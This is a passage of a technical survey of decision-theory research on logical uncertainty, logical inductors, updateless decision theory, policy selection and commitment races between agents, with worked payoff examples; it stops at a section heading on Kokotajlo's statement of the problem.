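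Researchers worked on the logical coin in September 2013 at a workshop of the Berkeley-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, they wanted an agent that would pay in the counterfactual mugging without letting the digit affect its choice, but would still calculate the digit if someone offered it an ordinary bet.

The first attempt was to build a random mathematical theory one axiom at a time, rejecting an axiom only if it led to a contradiction with a short proof. This method can get stuck, because adding a statement and adding its negation may both lead to short contradictions. A later attempt, which seemed to work, gives some weight to each of several theories, such as PA plus "the digit is even" and PA plus "the digit is odd", without requiring all of them to be consistent. To judge an action, it samples random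 proofs from these theories and looks at those that show what the action leads to. The resulting probabilities remain coherent even if a theory contains a contradiction.

An agent built this way would pay Omega but would also accept an ordinary bet on the digit without first checking the digit. To fix this, the researchers had the agent choose a program to run instead of an action, an idea they took from Dai. The agent can then choose a program that calculates the digit and accepts the bet only if it would win. The method still depends on someone supplying a prior with the right theories and weights.

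UDT also had a gap in how it compares policies. It evaluates each policy by supposing that the agent's program returns it, but the program will return only one. For every other policy the supposition is logically false, and if it has probability zero, ordinary probabilities conditional on it are undefined. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) suggested that a better understanding of reasoning under logical uncertainty might help, but there was no satisfactory theory of such reasoning yet.

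### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for logical uncertainty. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at MIRI explained why, using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2.

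People can be uncertain about mathematical facts. Asked for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, most would give each possible digit a probability of about one tenth. Yuan (2016) noted in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that they do this even though nobody has proved that the digits of pi occur equally often. *Embedded Agency* (2019) pointed out that any computable set of beliefs about logic must leave out some implications, because there are always more of them.

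Garrabrant and his co-authors treated beliefs about mathematics as prices in a market. The traders are programs that buy and sell shares in response to each day's prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the market prices the sentence at 50 cents on a given day, the reasoner gives it a probability of 50% that day. A slow theorem-proving process adds to a list of established sentences.

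A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A gain or loss is possible if it would result from some assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with the list so far. An efficient trader is one whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of days, and a market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it.

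If the market kept pricing sentences of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 20 cents, and about one in ten of them is true, a trader could sell a share in each and gain about 10 cents a share on average, so its profits would keep growing. The prices of these sentences must therefore end up near 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar argument to show why each price converges. If a price kept rising and falling by a substantial amount forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

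They also stated that for any such theorem-proving process there is a computable logical inductor. Its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and it can often recognise mathematical patterns long before anyone has proved them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasted this with programs that act only on proofs, which either prove a statement within the allotted search or do not. Garrabrant and his co-authors acknowledged that their algorithm is impractical and wastes computing resources. It also makes no decisions, even about what to think about next.

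### No way back to the prior

In April 2017, Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* described two problems for an agent that uses a logical inductor to make choices. One is how the agent can learn what would follow from actions it never takes. The other, which he called "no updatelessness for computations", is closely related to the counterfactual mugging.

An agent must choose 5 or 10. It knows the value of a hidden bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A much more powerful predictor does not know b but can predict accurately what the agent would do for either value. The agent's payoff is

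U = (A + 100 × b × Q(A = 5 | b = 0)) / 1000,

where A is the number the agent chooses and Q is the probability that the predictor assigns. If b is 1, the agent earns a large bonus for being predicted to choose 5 when b is 0.

If the predictor is accurate, the best policy is to choose 5 if b is 0 and 10 if b is 1. Leaving out the division by 1000, its expected value is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (10 + 100) = 57.5, compared with 10 for always choosing 10. But an agent that uses its current beliefs will almost always choose 10. If b is 0, the agent will get no bonus, so it prefers 10 to 5. If b is 1, it has no control over what it would have done had b been 0, so it again prefers 10. Before learning b, it would want to commit to the better policy.

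Garrabrant argued that this contrived case represents a common situation. People who don't know a secret may still refuse to answer questions, even though refusing hurts them somewhat socially, so that a refusal will reveal nothing when they do know one. Poker players likewise gain by acting in ways that don't reveal their cards.

A Bayesian agent's current beliefs are its prior updated on a known set of observations, so it could solve the problem as UDT does, by returning to the prior it held before learning b. A logical inductor does not separate its beliefs into a prior and observations. Its current prices reflect the trades of many programs, each of which may have done its own calculations. An agent could save an old set of prices, but those would also leave out everything else it had learned since.

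### Thin logical priors

Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* had described the difficulty more generally. Learning a fact seems to change what an agent cares about. Before it knows a digit of pi, it gives weight to both the case where the digit is even and the case where it is odd. Once it knows, it may stop caring about one of them. The earlier agent then has different goals from the later agent and a reason to bind it, much as Dai's agent had a reason to prevent its concern from narrowing.

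Benson-Tilsen proposed a "thin" logical prior as a solution. An algorithm must be able to compute this prior, which should contain only a fixed set of mathematical facts, however long the agent spends refining it. The prior must also give sensible answers about what would follow from each policy, and it must still let the agent use new calculations, for instance by choosing a policy that specifies what to do after each possible result. Nobody could use the facts already in the prior to mug the agent, which Benson-Tilsen considered acceptable because instability arises only when the agent learns new facts.

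A prior that includes too much information can lead the agent to refuse to pay in the mugging. If the prior gives probability r to the digit being odd, then paying is worth 100r − 10(1 − r), or 110r − 10. The agent will refuse if r is below 1/11, which happens when the prior includes strong evidence that the digit is even. In agent simulates predictor, a prior that includes the prediction causes a similar problem, because it leads the agent to take both boxes.

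A prior that contains too little information also fails. Suppose it still assigns each parity a probability of one half but doesn't include how Omega's program responds to the agent. If it assigns probability q to Omega rewarding an agent that would pay, with no reward otherwise, then paying has an expected value of 50q − 5, and the agent will refuse if q is below 0.1. Raising q requires analysing Omega's program, but that program also calculates the digit, so the analysis that shows why paying is worthwhile may also reveal that the digit is even.

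A logical inductor gives no control over which of these facts it learns. Benson-Tilsen observed that its traders pick up mathematical facts "behind the scenes" as they compute for longer. The inductor may at first give a distant binary digit of pi a probability of one half, but later the probability will be close to 0 or 1, even though nobody has supplied the answer. Once a calculation has returned 0, there is no reliable way to find out what the inductor would have believed had the result been 1.

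A commenter thought this hidden learning was worth studying as a problem about beliefs, separately from decision theory. Some traders might predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relies on the prices. Benson-Tilsen also questioned whether a thin prior is the right thing to look for. Human judgement may partly determine what counts as a sensible view of the consequences, in which case mathematics alone could not single out a good prior.

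Benson-Tilsen contrasted a thin prior with a "small" one, a finite set of beliefs that an agent calculates once and then uses to decide what to calculate next. An agent with a small prior would probably be stable, but only because it would keep doing whatever had looked best when it calculated those beliefs, so we could infer little about its behavior from its stability. He would still accept a small prior as a solution if it contained enough information for the agent to learn from later calculations and the agent's designers understood the prior well enough.

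## Attempts to build logical updatelessness, 2016 to 2018

A logical inductor does not keep its starting probabilities separate from what it has learned, so an agent that uses one has no prior to return to. In *Universal Inductors* (2016), Garrabrant described a variant that seemed to have such a prior. A universal inductor is a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of bits, where each bit stands for a statement and is 1 if the statement is true. The distributions meet the standard for a logical inductor, but no theorem prover supplies them with proven sentences. Someone adds the mathematics only afterward, by matching the bits to sentences and conditioning on theorems. Conditioning on the theorems of Peano arithmetic produces a logical inductor for arithmetic, and conditioning the same distributions on the theorems of ZFC produces one for set theory.

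The unconditioned distribution looked like the prior that UDT needs. Garrabrant built an agent from a deductive process, which outputs mathematical facts, and a decision process, which chooses a policy that assigns one of two actions to each possible output of the deductive process. The decision process groups the bit strings by the policy it outputs in them, calculates the expected utility within each group, and picks the policy whose group has the highest. The agent then applies this policy to the facts the deductive process has found.

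Garrabrant reported that the construction fails, as the counterfactual mugging illustrates. An agent pays only if its prior gives some weight to the digit of pi being odd when it is in fact even. But when a string starts out like pi, a powerful universal inductor gives high probability to it continuing like pi, even without any information linking the string to arithmetic. This is because a short program can print the digits of pi forever, while a string that matches pi for a long way and then departs from it takes a longer description and so gets much less probability.

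The inductor is uncertain about which mathematical theory it is dealing with, while the mugging requires uncertainty about the result of a particular calculation. By April 2017, Garrabrant had concluded that universal inductors do not work for this purpose. One reader still thought they were a useful analogy, because asking what an uncomputable oracle would answer is a little like asking what a very long calculation would return.

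### Actions the agent never takes

An agent that compares policies also has to estimate what would happen under the ones it rejects. Garrabrant showed how this can go wrong even in an easy choice, where an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. In each round, the agent uses its logical inductor to estimate its payoff given that it takes $5 and given that it takes $10. It takes $5 if the first estimate is higher, and $10 otherwise.

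Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth in the logical inductor's market. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes $5, and nothing if it takes $10. Each bet lapses if its condition isn't met. The prices follow the bets, so the agent takes $5. The bet about taking $5 was accurate and the absurd bet about taking $10 lapses, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The other traders are too poor to correct the price. The definition of a logical inductor allows this, so the agent may go on taking $5 forever.

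One repair is exploration, in which the agent takes each action at random with some small probability. It then sometimes takes the $10, the trader loses money, and the agent learns to take the $10 in nearly every round. But an agent that makes many decisions may do something disastrous while exploring. Exploration can also teach it the wrong lesson, because an action taken at random differs from the same action taken on purpose.

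In Garrabrant's example, the agent gets slightly more for taking 10 than for taking 5, but much more if its own inductor assigns a high probability to its taking 5. This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has exactly the agent's beliefs. The inductor cannot predict when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whichever action the agent takes when exploring. Taking 10 therefore always looks slightly better, and the agent settles on it and misses the large reward. For a similar reason, an exploring agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that is trying to imitate it.

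One reader proposed adding traders that bet on every action, so that the market always gives each action some minimum probability. This would not expose the bad trader, since a conditional contract loses money only if the agent takes the action. Another reader noted that the agent can choose between $5 and $10 just by proving what each action yields. Garrabrant was using this easy case to illustrate a difficulty that matters when the agent cannot find such a proof.

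### Averaging over a series of problems

In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), Abram Demski asked whether logical updatelessness would still be hard if someone had solved the problem of untaken actions. He assumed a system of axioms, C, that can reason about computations and that people trust at least as much as their own intuitions about what would have happened. Under this assumption, if C proves that taking the $10 would have been worse, then it would have been. Nobody has such a system, so the choice between $5 and $10 is settled only by assumption.

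It does not make an agent pay in the counterfactual mugging. When the digit is even, nothing makes C imply that paying would have made it odd, so paying still looks like a loss of $10. Demski therefore had the agent consider a series of muggings, each based on the next digit of pi. If half the digits are even, always paying earns more on average than always refusing.

His procedure, average decision theory, starts with a sequence of decision problems, a finite set of strategies and a small tolerance ε. When the agent reaches problem n, it first works out which strategy it used last. Then it uses C to calculate what each strategy s would have earned on the earlier problems, and takes the average:

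V(s) = (U₁(s) + U₂(s) + … + Uₙ₋₁(s)) / (n − 1).

Here Uᵢ(s) is the utility the agent would have received on problem i by following s. If another strategy's average exceeds the current one's by more than ε, the agent switches to it. Otherwise it keeps its current strategy. The tolerance ε prevents the agent from switching back and forth between strategies that do about equally well.

Demski proved that the agent's long-run average earnings are at most ε below those of the best strategy in the set. The theorem requires each strategy's average to approach a limit. It also requires that two strategies that act alike from some point onward have the same long-run average, so that early mistakes don't affect it. Once the averages have nearly settled, no other strategy can pull ahead of the current one by more than ε, and the agent stops switching. From then on it acts as that strategy does, so it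 has the same long-run average.

If the averages are too hard to calculate, a logical inductor can estimate them, and the proof still holds. But the proof fails if a single early decision has permanent effects. In that case, the agent ignores those effects when it chooses.

A more basic weakness is that someone must choose the sequence. If it includes only digits of pi that are even, the agent loses $10 in every round if it pays, so it learns to refuse, even though each individual mugging is the same as before. Demski compared the sequence to the prior in UDT, because it determines which possibilities the agent prepares for, and suggested choosing the broader sequence when in doubt. A commenter said the averaging introduced artificial uncertainty about mathematics. Demski thought the agent was instead pretending not to know which problem in the sequence it was facing, which requires a series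 of problems but doesn't require the agent to forget any particular digit.

### Choosing a policy early

Demski's next proposal dropped the series. Writing as abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he had the agent stop partway through its calculations, choose a policy, and then continue. The method is called policy selection, and it takes four steps:

1. Run a logical inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, an agent that will eventually run for a million steps stops after about 20.
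2. Use these early probabilities to estimate how well each policy on a list would do, and choose the best.
3. Run the inductor to step n.
4. Give the policy the later probabilities, and take the action it returns.

Writing m for f(n), the choice in the second step is

best policy = argmax over p in Πₙ of Eₘ( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ).

Πₙ is the list of policies and Eₘ is the expected value after m steps. The formula uses an unspecified problem x instead of n because n may be so large that the early market has not begun to trade sentences about it. The agent estimates how a policy would do on a problem with the same early stage as its own.

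The list must grow with n to eventually include the best policy. If it grows too fast, most of the estimates will be poor, and the top-rated policy will often be one the market has overrated. If it grows more slowly, a trader can profit by betting against all the top-rated policies, which corrects their prices. Demski did not work out a safe growth rate but thought one probably exists. The agent also occasionally picks a policy at random, so it cannot underrate the $10 forever.

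In the mugging with a logical coin, the agent pays if the inductor cannot work out the digit in f(n) steps, because the agent then chooses its policy before learning the answer.

The "agent simulates predictor" problem works similarly. Demski gave the predictor enough time to run its inductor for g(n) steps, which is fewer than n, so the agent can eventually see what the predictor did. If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can reproduce the agent's choice of policy and respond to it. If the predictor puts money in box B in proportion to its confidence that the agent will take one box, the agent does best by always taking one box. If the predictor fills box B whenever its confidence is at least 95%, the agent can choose a policy that takes one box just over 95% of the time.

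The timing is harder to get right when a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. Planting is bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. An agent that already knows it exists has no reason to plant. Policy selection works only if the agent chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists, and it may be able to infer this immediately from basic axioms about itself or from its first sense data.

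Another test, XOR blackmail, checks whether an agent can avoid paying for good news. A reliable predictor sends the agent a letter asking for money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has struck, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. For an agent that has received the letter, paying is evidence that there was no disaster, so an EDT agent pays. Let the disaster have probability d and cost L, and let the payment be c. A policy of refusing costs dL on average. Under a policy of paying, the letter arrives whenever there is no disaster, so the expected cost is

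dL + (1 − d)c.

The disaster is equally likely under both policies, and paying only adds to the cost. The agent chooses to refuse.

Demski was less sure about the prisoner's dilemma. One plausible result is that each agent cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate that the other will. Two such agents would push each other towards full cooperation. This is not an equilibrium, though, because each could gain by cooperating slightly less often. The outcome could also change greatly if the two agents used different functions f.

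### The troll under the bridge

Policy selection fails in a problem called Troll Bridge, whatever f is. An agent gets 5 if it stays on its side of a bridge and 10 if it crosses on purpose. If it crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Here S is the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". If the inductor has a proof of S by step f(n), the agent will choose a policy of staying, which is worth 5. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. S would therefore be true if it were provable. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove S without assuming that S is provable, and from then on it crosses only when it explores.

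Making f grow more slowly only delays this, since the early stage will eventually be long enough to include the proof. Demski, who credited the main ideas to a colleague, said he had not checked the sketch in detail. Paul Christiano doubted that it works, and asked what happens if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth strongly favours crossing. Demski replied that this trader would be ruined as soon as the theorem prover proved that crossing is bad, at least if the market treats proven sentences as certain. He agreed that the argument needed more checking.

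An agent could cross by giving less than full weight to what it has proved, or by using a separate account of each action's consequences, such as a causal one, instead of conditioning on its own choice. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treated both as easy ways out and sought a solution that respects every proof.

### Where to stop and choose

Policy selection resembled UDT2, which Dai had proposed on a mailing list in 2011. Christiano asked whether either solved a problem that the other did not. Demski knew of none, but policy selection had a precise definition, and its designer could use f to set how updateless the agent would be. He called it "just a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. The agent must choose its policy late enough to have sensible beliefs, but before it learns the facts it should ignore.

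A slower f makes the agent pay in muggings that depend on easier-to-compute digits, but the agent also takes longer to reach sensible policies, because it chooses them with cruder beliefs. Suppose the mugging depends on whether a very large number is prime. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) asked how many of the known shortcuts for recognising primes the agent should use before it decides whether to pay.

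Another commenter tried to make the problem precise with proofs of different lengths. The agent can search short proofs, the predictor can search medium ones, and only a long proof settles whether the digit is even or odd. When the digit is odd, the predictor pays $100 if it finds a medium proof that the agent would pay on an even digit. The agent looks for short proofs of what it would get from each action in the even and odd cases. It finds that paying leads to −$10 in the even case and $100 in the odd case. It can't find a better result for refusing, so it pays.

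However, it pays for a poor reason. It never works out what refusing is worth, because it does not know that the coin is hard. For all it can prove, there may be a medium proof that the digit is odd. "If the digit is even, the agent pays" would then follow trivially, and the predictor would reward every agent, including those that refuse. A reply suggested that a logical inductor would do better, since it could guess from experience that a particular digit is hard to calculate. The commenter accepted that this might work, but pointed out that the agent would still need to know how long to run the inductor before choosing.

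*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguished "all-upside" from "mixed-upside" cases. Agent simulates predictor is all-upside, because an agent that takes one box gets the million dollars in the same situation in which it chooses. The mugging is mixed-upside, because an agent that pays loses money, and the benefit goes to a version of itself that it no longer believes exists. Whether that is a good trade depends on the prior, which is unclear when the uncertainty is about mathematics. Policy selection treats both types the same way. The post suggested that all-upside cases might permit stronger guarantees, with a compromise like policy selection for the rest.

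Richard Ngo later suggested running the inductor for an even shorter time, f(f(n)) steps, to decide how to use the beliefs it has after f(n). Martín Soto answered that extra levels help in some cases, but the least informed stage still makes the first choice. Demski preferred to rely on human intuitions about which facts to set aside. An agent may give control to beings that people do not think exist if it sets aside too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it sets aside too little.

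### Delegating to a better-informed self

In October 2017, shortly before Demski published policy selection, Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* explained why this choice is harder for mathematics than for observations. It starts from the usual models of UDT, in which the agent can do any calculation from the beginning and later learns only from observation. The agent never becomes more capable, so its later selves only need to look up the action it chose for them at the start.

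If the agent is still learning mathematics, its later selves are more capable than the early self that chooses for them. The early self cannot list an action for every result they might calculate, so it must choose a complicated program for them to run. Garrabrant called this a problem of robust delegation, in which a limited agent tries to get a more powerful one to serve its aims. In most applications the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI, but here they are the same agent at different times. To avoid conflict between them, the agent needs a single centre of control that the early self can follow and the later self still serves.

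Garrabrant had also noticed that an agent that gains computing power and can rewrite itself will become logically updateless in this sense anyway, since its early self chooses the program that its later self runs. He found this description unsatisfying, because predicting what program an agent would write is much harder than examining how the agent decides. Christiano questioned whether this matters to someone building an agent. He argued that a builder who trusts the agent's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself, and that a builder who doesn't trust them is in trouble whatever the agent does.

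Garrabrant's framing also shows a limitation of policy selection, which is that the agent cannot revise its first choice of policy. Demski thought the chosen policy would probably have no reason to replace itself with another that runs about as fast, because it could use its inductor to estimate what the other policy would do, and do the same. But the chosen policy may not be able to imitate better ones. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use while remaining reflectively consistent, and he did not expect policy selection to lead to one.

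### Doubts about the goal

In 2018, a contributor who had been discussing the subject with Demski returned to universal inductors and began to doubt that full logical updatelessness is attainable. The contributor considered an agent that has the probabilities a universal inductor reaches in the limit. The agent conditions on a long run of the binary digits of pi and faces a mugging based on a much later digit, with 1 counting as odd and 0 as even. As Garrabrant had found, it already gives a high probability to the digit's true value. Suppose that probability is 99%. If the digit is odd, a policy of paying is worth

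0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $10 = $98.90,

and if the digit is even, it is worth

0.01 × $100 − 0.99 × $10 = −$8.90.

So the agent's policy is to pay only when the digit is odd, which costs it nothing because Omega never asks for money in that case. Garrabrant had counted the inductor's knowledge of the digits as a failure, but here the agent does better than one that always pays.

Omega could try to prevent this by making the agent's calculation return "even". The contributor argued that a universal inductor is very hard to fool in this way because its traders include every efficient method of calculating pi. These include algorithms nobody has invented yet, algorithms that work on encrypted numbers, and algorithms that check themselves for tampering. To fool them all, Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics, until no coherent supposition was left.

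Omega could change only the calculations that it recognises, but then its prediction would depend on how the agent thinks. For example, two inductors might consider a digit of pi that is really odd. One calculates pi in a form that Omega doesn't recognise, so it still concludes that the digit is odd and adopts a policy of paying. The other accepts the false digit and refuses to pay. The first gets $100 and the second gets nothing, because their internal workings differ. The contributor considered this problem unfair. An agent might handle hard cases through policy selection or by modifying itself, but there would be no principled solution, because there are no facts about what would happen if mathematics were different.

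The contributor also thought the argument from reflective consistency was weaker than it had seemed. Suppose the coin in a mugging is a bit that matches an earlier bit 75% of the time. The earlier bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For this example, Omega gives the agent $2 on a 1 if it would have paid $1 on a 0. Always paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If the agent may look at the earlier bit first, it can pay only when that bit is 1. This is worth

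0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

The agent gains by updating on the earlier bit if Omega holds that bit fixed when it considers how the later one might have turned out. In general, an agent should learn everything Omega holds fixed before choosing a policy. The contributor had proved this for ordinary probabilities, but noted that the proof does not strictly cover logical inductors. On this view, logical updatelessness has more to do with influencing the calculation a predictor actually runs than with caring about impossible worlds.

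A commenter objected that the logical mugging depends on a digit the agent cannot work out in advance. An inductor with limited time could not know such a digit, however many earlier ones it had seen. Another commenter described a mugging in which Omega never has to imagine false mathematics or tamper with a calculation. Nobody can yet calculate the digit, but everyone will be able to later. Omega now estimates the probability q that the agent will pay $10 if the digit proves to be even, and commits to that estimate. Once the digit is known, Omega gives the agent $100 with probability q if it is odd, and the agent chooses whether to pay if it is even. An agent that will reliably pay can again expect $45, and one that will reliably refuse can expect nothing. An agent that waits until it knows the digit is even before deciding would still have done better, by its earlier probabilities, if it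 had been bound to pay.

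## The commitment races problem, 2009 to 2019

In the mugging with a logical coin, an agent can earn the reward by settling on a policy before it has calculated much. When several agents reason about one another, committing early can lead to a commitment race, in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have done. Contributors to LessWrong discussed such situations in 2009, and Daniel Kokotajlo described the general problem in 2019.

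### Who decides first?

The early discussion was about timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's proposal, under which an agent chooses as though it controlled the result of its calculation wherever that calculation takes place. In August 2009, Dai described a game in which a TDT agent does worse than a CDT agent. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players is better off defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing.

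Omega has built two TDT agents that cannot modify themselves. A player submits a third agent, and Omega's agents read its source code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play one prisoner's dilemma, without telling either whom it faces. Suppose the player submits a CDT agent, which always defects. If picked, each of Omega's agents is equally likely to face its twin, which will make the same choice, or the CDT agent. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, and defecting has an expected payoff of 1, so Omega's agents cooperate. The CDT agent gets 6 if Omega picks it, while a TDT agent in its place would get only 5.

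Yudkowsky replied that Omega's agents might instead defect whenever the player submits a CDT agent, to discourage players from doing so. The outcome then depends on whether the player responds to the policy of Omega's agents or those agents respond to the player's choice. Yudkowsky regarded who acts first in such negotiations as an open problem.

Dai suggested ordering decisions by who can simulate whom. If A can work out what B will do, but B cannot do the same for A, B's decision comes first. A then has to take B's decision as given, and B can treat A's decision as a response.

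This order can favour the weaker agent. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. If B throws his steering wheel out of the window and A foresees it, A can only swerve or crash. Yudkowsky thought that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, because it can always use less. He also argued that if both agents want to go first, probably neither will, and no fixed order can be the solution. Dai doubted that an agent could always choose to use less computing power. Its opponents might reason the same way and restrain themselves too, or they might distrust an agent they could not simulate.

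A race to commit arises only when an agent gains from others knowing what it will do, which is not always the case. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose move is predictable loses. A commander gains by knowing the enemy's plans while concealing his own. When a buyer and a seller are both unsure of the market price, each may want the other to name a figure first.

In another early thread, participants discussed agents that bind themselves to fight unless others hand over resources. One participant suggested building an AI that starts with CDT and later improves how it makes decisions. When such an AI rewrites itself, it treats everything that has already happened as fixed. Another participant objected that an alien AI could bind itself to start a war with any AI descended from a CDT agent unless that AI handed over 99% of its resources, even if the war would destroy them both.

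The first participant asked why CDT was special, since any AI might pay if the threat were provable and war were worse. The objector answered that the alien would first estimate what it would gain from the threat. The alien could be sure that the descendant of a CDT agent would pay. An updateless agent might refuse, because it would consider how its decision was connected to the alien's estimate, and the alien would have no reason to make a threat it expected to fail. The objector was not certain of this, because UDT did not fully specify what the agent would do.

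The threat works only if the victim knows about the commitment. The objector suggested that a very powerful AI might infer the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, then simulate events until another AI appeared. It could learn the other AI's source code this way without exchanging a message. A reader doubted this, because quantum mechanics seems to make some events truly random.

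### Logical time

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, writing as abramdemski, 2018) used the term "logical time" for an ordering similar to Dai's. In this ordering, one event comes before another if the second depends on working out the first, even if the first never physically happens. Demski meant the term as an aid to intuition and did not want anyone to define it formally.

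For example, a chess player imagines moving a bishop, sees that the game would be lost several moves later, and leaves the bishop where it is. Although the imagined game never takes place on the board, it is logically earlier than the player's real move, because that move depends on how the imagined game went.

An agent that predicts another agent's decision is trying to move later in logical time. It works out what the other agent will do, or finds good evidence of it, before making its own choice. The agent it predicts moves logically first.

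An agent moves first in a commitment race by being simple enough for others to predict, regardless of when it commits. A simple machine that always drives straight can influence people before anyone has built it, provided they can foresee that they will meet it. If an agent studies its rivals for years and secretly commits itself on Monday, its commitment has no effect on what they decide on Tuesday if they cannot anticipate its conclusion. An agent that reasons at length about everyone else is usually harder to predict, so it tends to move later.

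Ordinary game theory also separates the order of decisions from the time at which people act. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains that game theorists call two choices simultaneous if each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. Choices can be simultaneous in this sense even if one player acts an hour before the other.

Demski also described a simple model of logical time, in which a program proves theorems in order of proof length and a fact's place in logical time is the point at which the program proves it. This order can form a loop in problems like agent simulates predictor, where the predictor has stronger axioms and finishes first. The agent treats the prediction as earlier than its own choice, but the prediction also depends on that choice, so each is in a sense later than the other.

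The title of abramdemski's post refers to another consequence of this view. An agent may predict how a game will go by examining similar games small enough to work through, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. These games act as earlier rounds of the current one. Two agents who understand this could therefore play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move, even if they meet only once.

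Repetition makes many bad outcomes possible as well as good ones. The folk theorem states, roughly, that players in a repeated game can sustain almost any outcome if they expect the others to punish departures from it. Two players may cooperate throughout or defect almost all the time. They cannot tell which of these patterns they will follow just from knowing that they can learn from logically earlier rounds.

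### Two updateless agents

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski argued that UDT goes wrong in games with several agents because of its basic approach. A UDT agent does well against an updateful agent that can see its policy. In Chicken, it can adopt a policy of driving straight, which makes swerving the other agent's best response. It can also adopt a policy of never giving in to bullies, which leaves the other agent no reason to bully it.

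Demski wrote that a UDT agent wants to move first in every game. He then corrected this to wanting the option of moving first, because deciding early can do no harm if one of the choices is to decide later. But he called a meeting between two UDT agents "a race to make the most uninformed decision", in which each tries to understand how the other's behaviour depends on its own, without updating on what it finds.

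The race gives agents conflicting reasons to think longer and to decide quickly. Choosing a whole policy takes more thought than choosing a single action, and choosing a policy in response to how others choose theirs takes even more. But an agent that wants others to respond to its commitments must decide quickly and in a simple, predictable way. Policy selection, in which an agent chooses its policy after a short calculation, does not remove this conflict.

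An agent also needs some idea of which equilibrium it is in. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Chicken has one equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and another in which the second does, and the drivers crash if each expects the other to swerve. Players using any decision theory may have to choose at the same time, but most can use past experience to guess which equilibrium the others expect. A UDT agent does not use that experience when it chooses its policy.

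Demski compared UDT to moral theories in which people agree on rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. A single agent can coordinate with all its possible future selves in this way because they share one prior. Two separate agents may not share a prior, and if each sets aside what it has learned, it also sets aside its evidence about which prior the other has gone back to.

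One reader of the post thought that a UDT agent could not lose by thinking more. The reader imagined a clever driver who turns himself into a madman who never swerves, in order to exploit the agent. If the agent would deliberately crash into such a madman, the clever driver would foresee this and not become one.

The reader then defined a version of UDT that looks for proofs of the payoff each action guarantees, and takes the action with the highest guaranteed payoff. In Chicken, this agent swerves unless it can prove that the other driver will swerve. Another commenter asked what a human should do against such an agent if it had enough computing power to simulate the human. The human should drive straight, because the agent would prove this and swerve. The reader accepted this result for a human who assumes that the agent's axioms are consistent. To make the human swerve, the agent would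 need to be logically updateless, choosing as though it had not yet proved what the human would do.

cousin_it argued that there is no best player of games with several agents, because the best strategy always depends on who else is playing. Demski did not expect to find a strategy that would beat every opponent. In problems with one agent, however, decision theory can say which choice is best given the agent's uncertainty, and he thought that UDT provided no equally satisfying account of games.

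### Chicken in numbers

An example made for this report shows how a commitment race can begin even if both sides understand its dangers. Two drivers are heading toward each other, and each can go straight or swerve. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if they crash, each gets 0. Each driver can either commit to going straight before learning anything about the other, or wait to see whether the other has committed and swerve if so. If both wait, we assume they agree to swerve.

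Let q be the probability that the other driver has already committed. Committing leads to a crash in that case and otherwise makes the other driver swerve, so its expected value is

q × 0 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4(1 − q).

Waiting yields 1 if the other driver has committed and 3 if not, so its expected value is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q.

Committing is better if 4 − 4q is greater than 3 − 2q, which holds when q is less than one half. Suppose each driver thinks there is a 30% chance that the other has committed. Each then expects 2.8 from committing and 2.4 from waiting, so both commit and crash. Each gets nothing, but would have received 3 if both had waited.

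Accurate beliefs would not remove the danger. If each driver commits with probability one half and knows that the other does too, committing and waiting both have an expected payoff of 2, so neither driver has a reason to change. They crash a quarter of the time, and their average payoff is 1 less than if both always waited.

### Kokotajlo's statement of the problem

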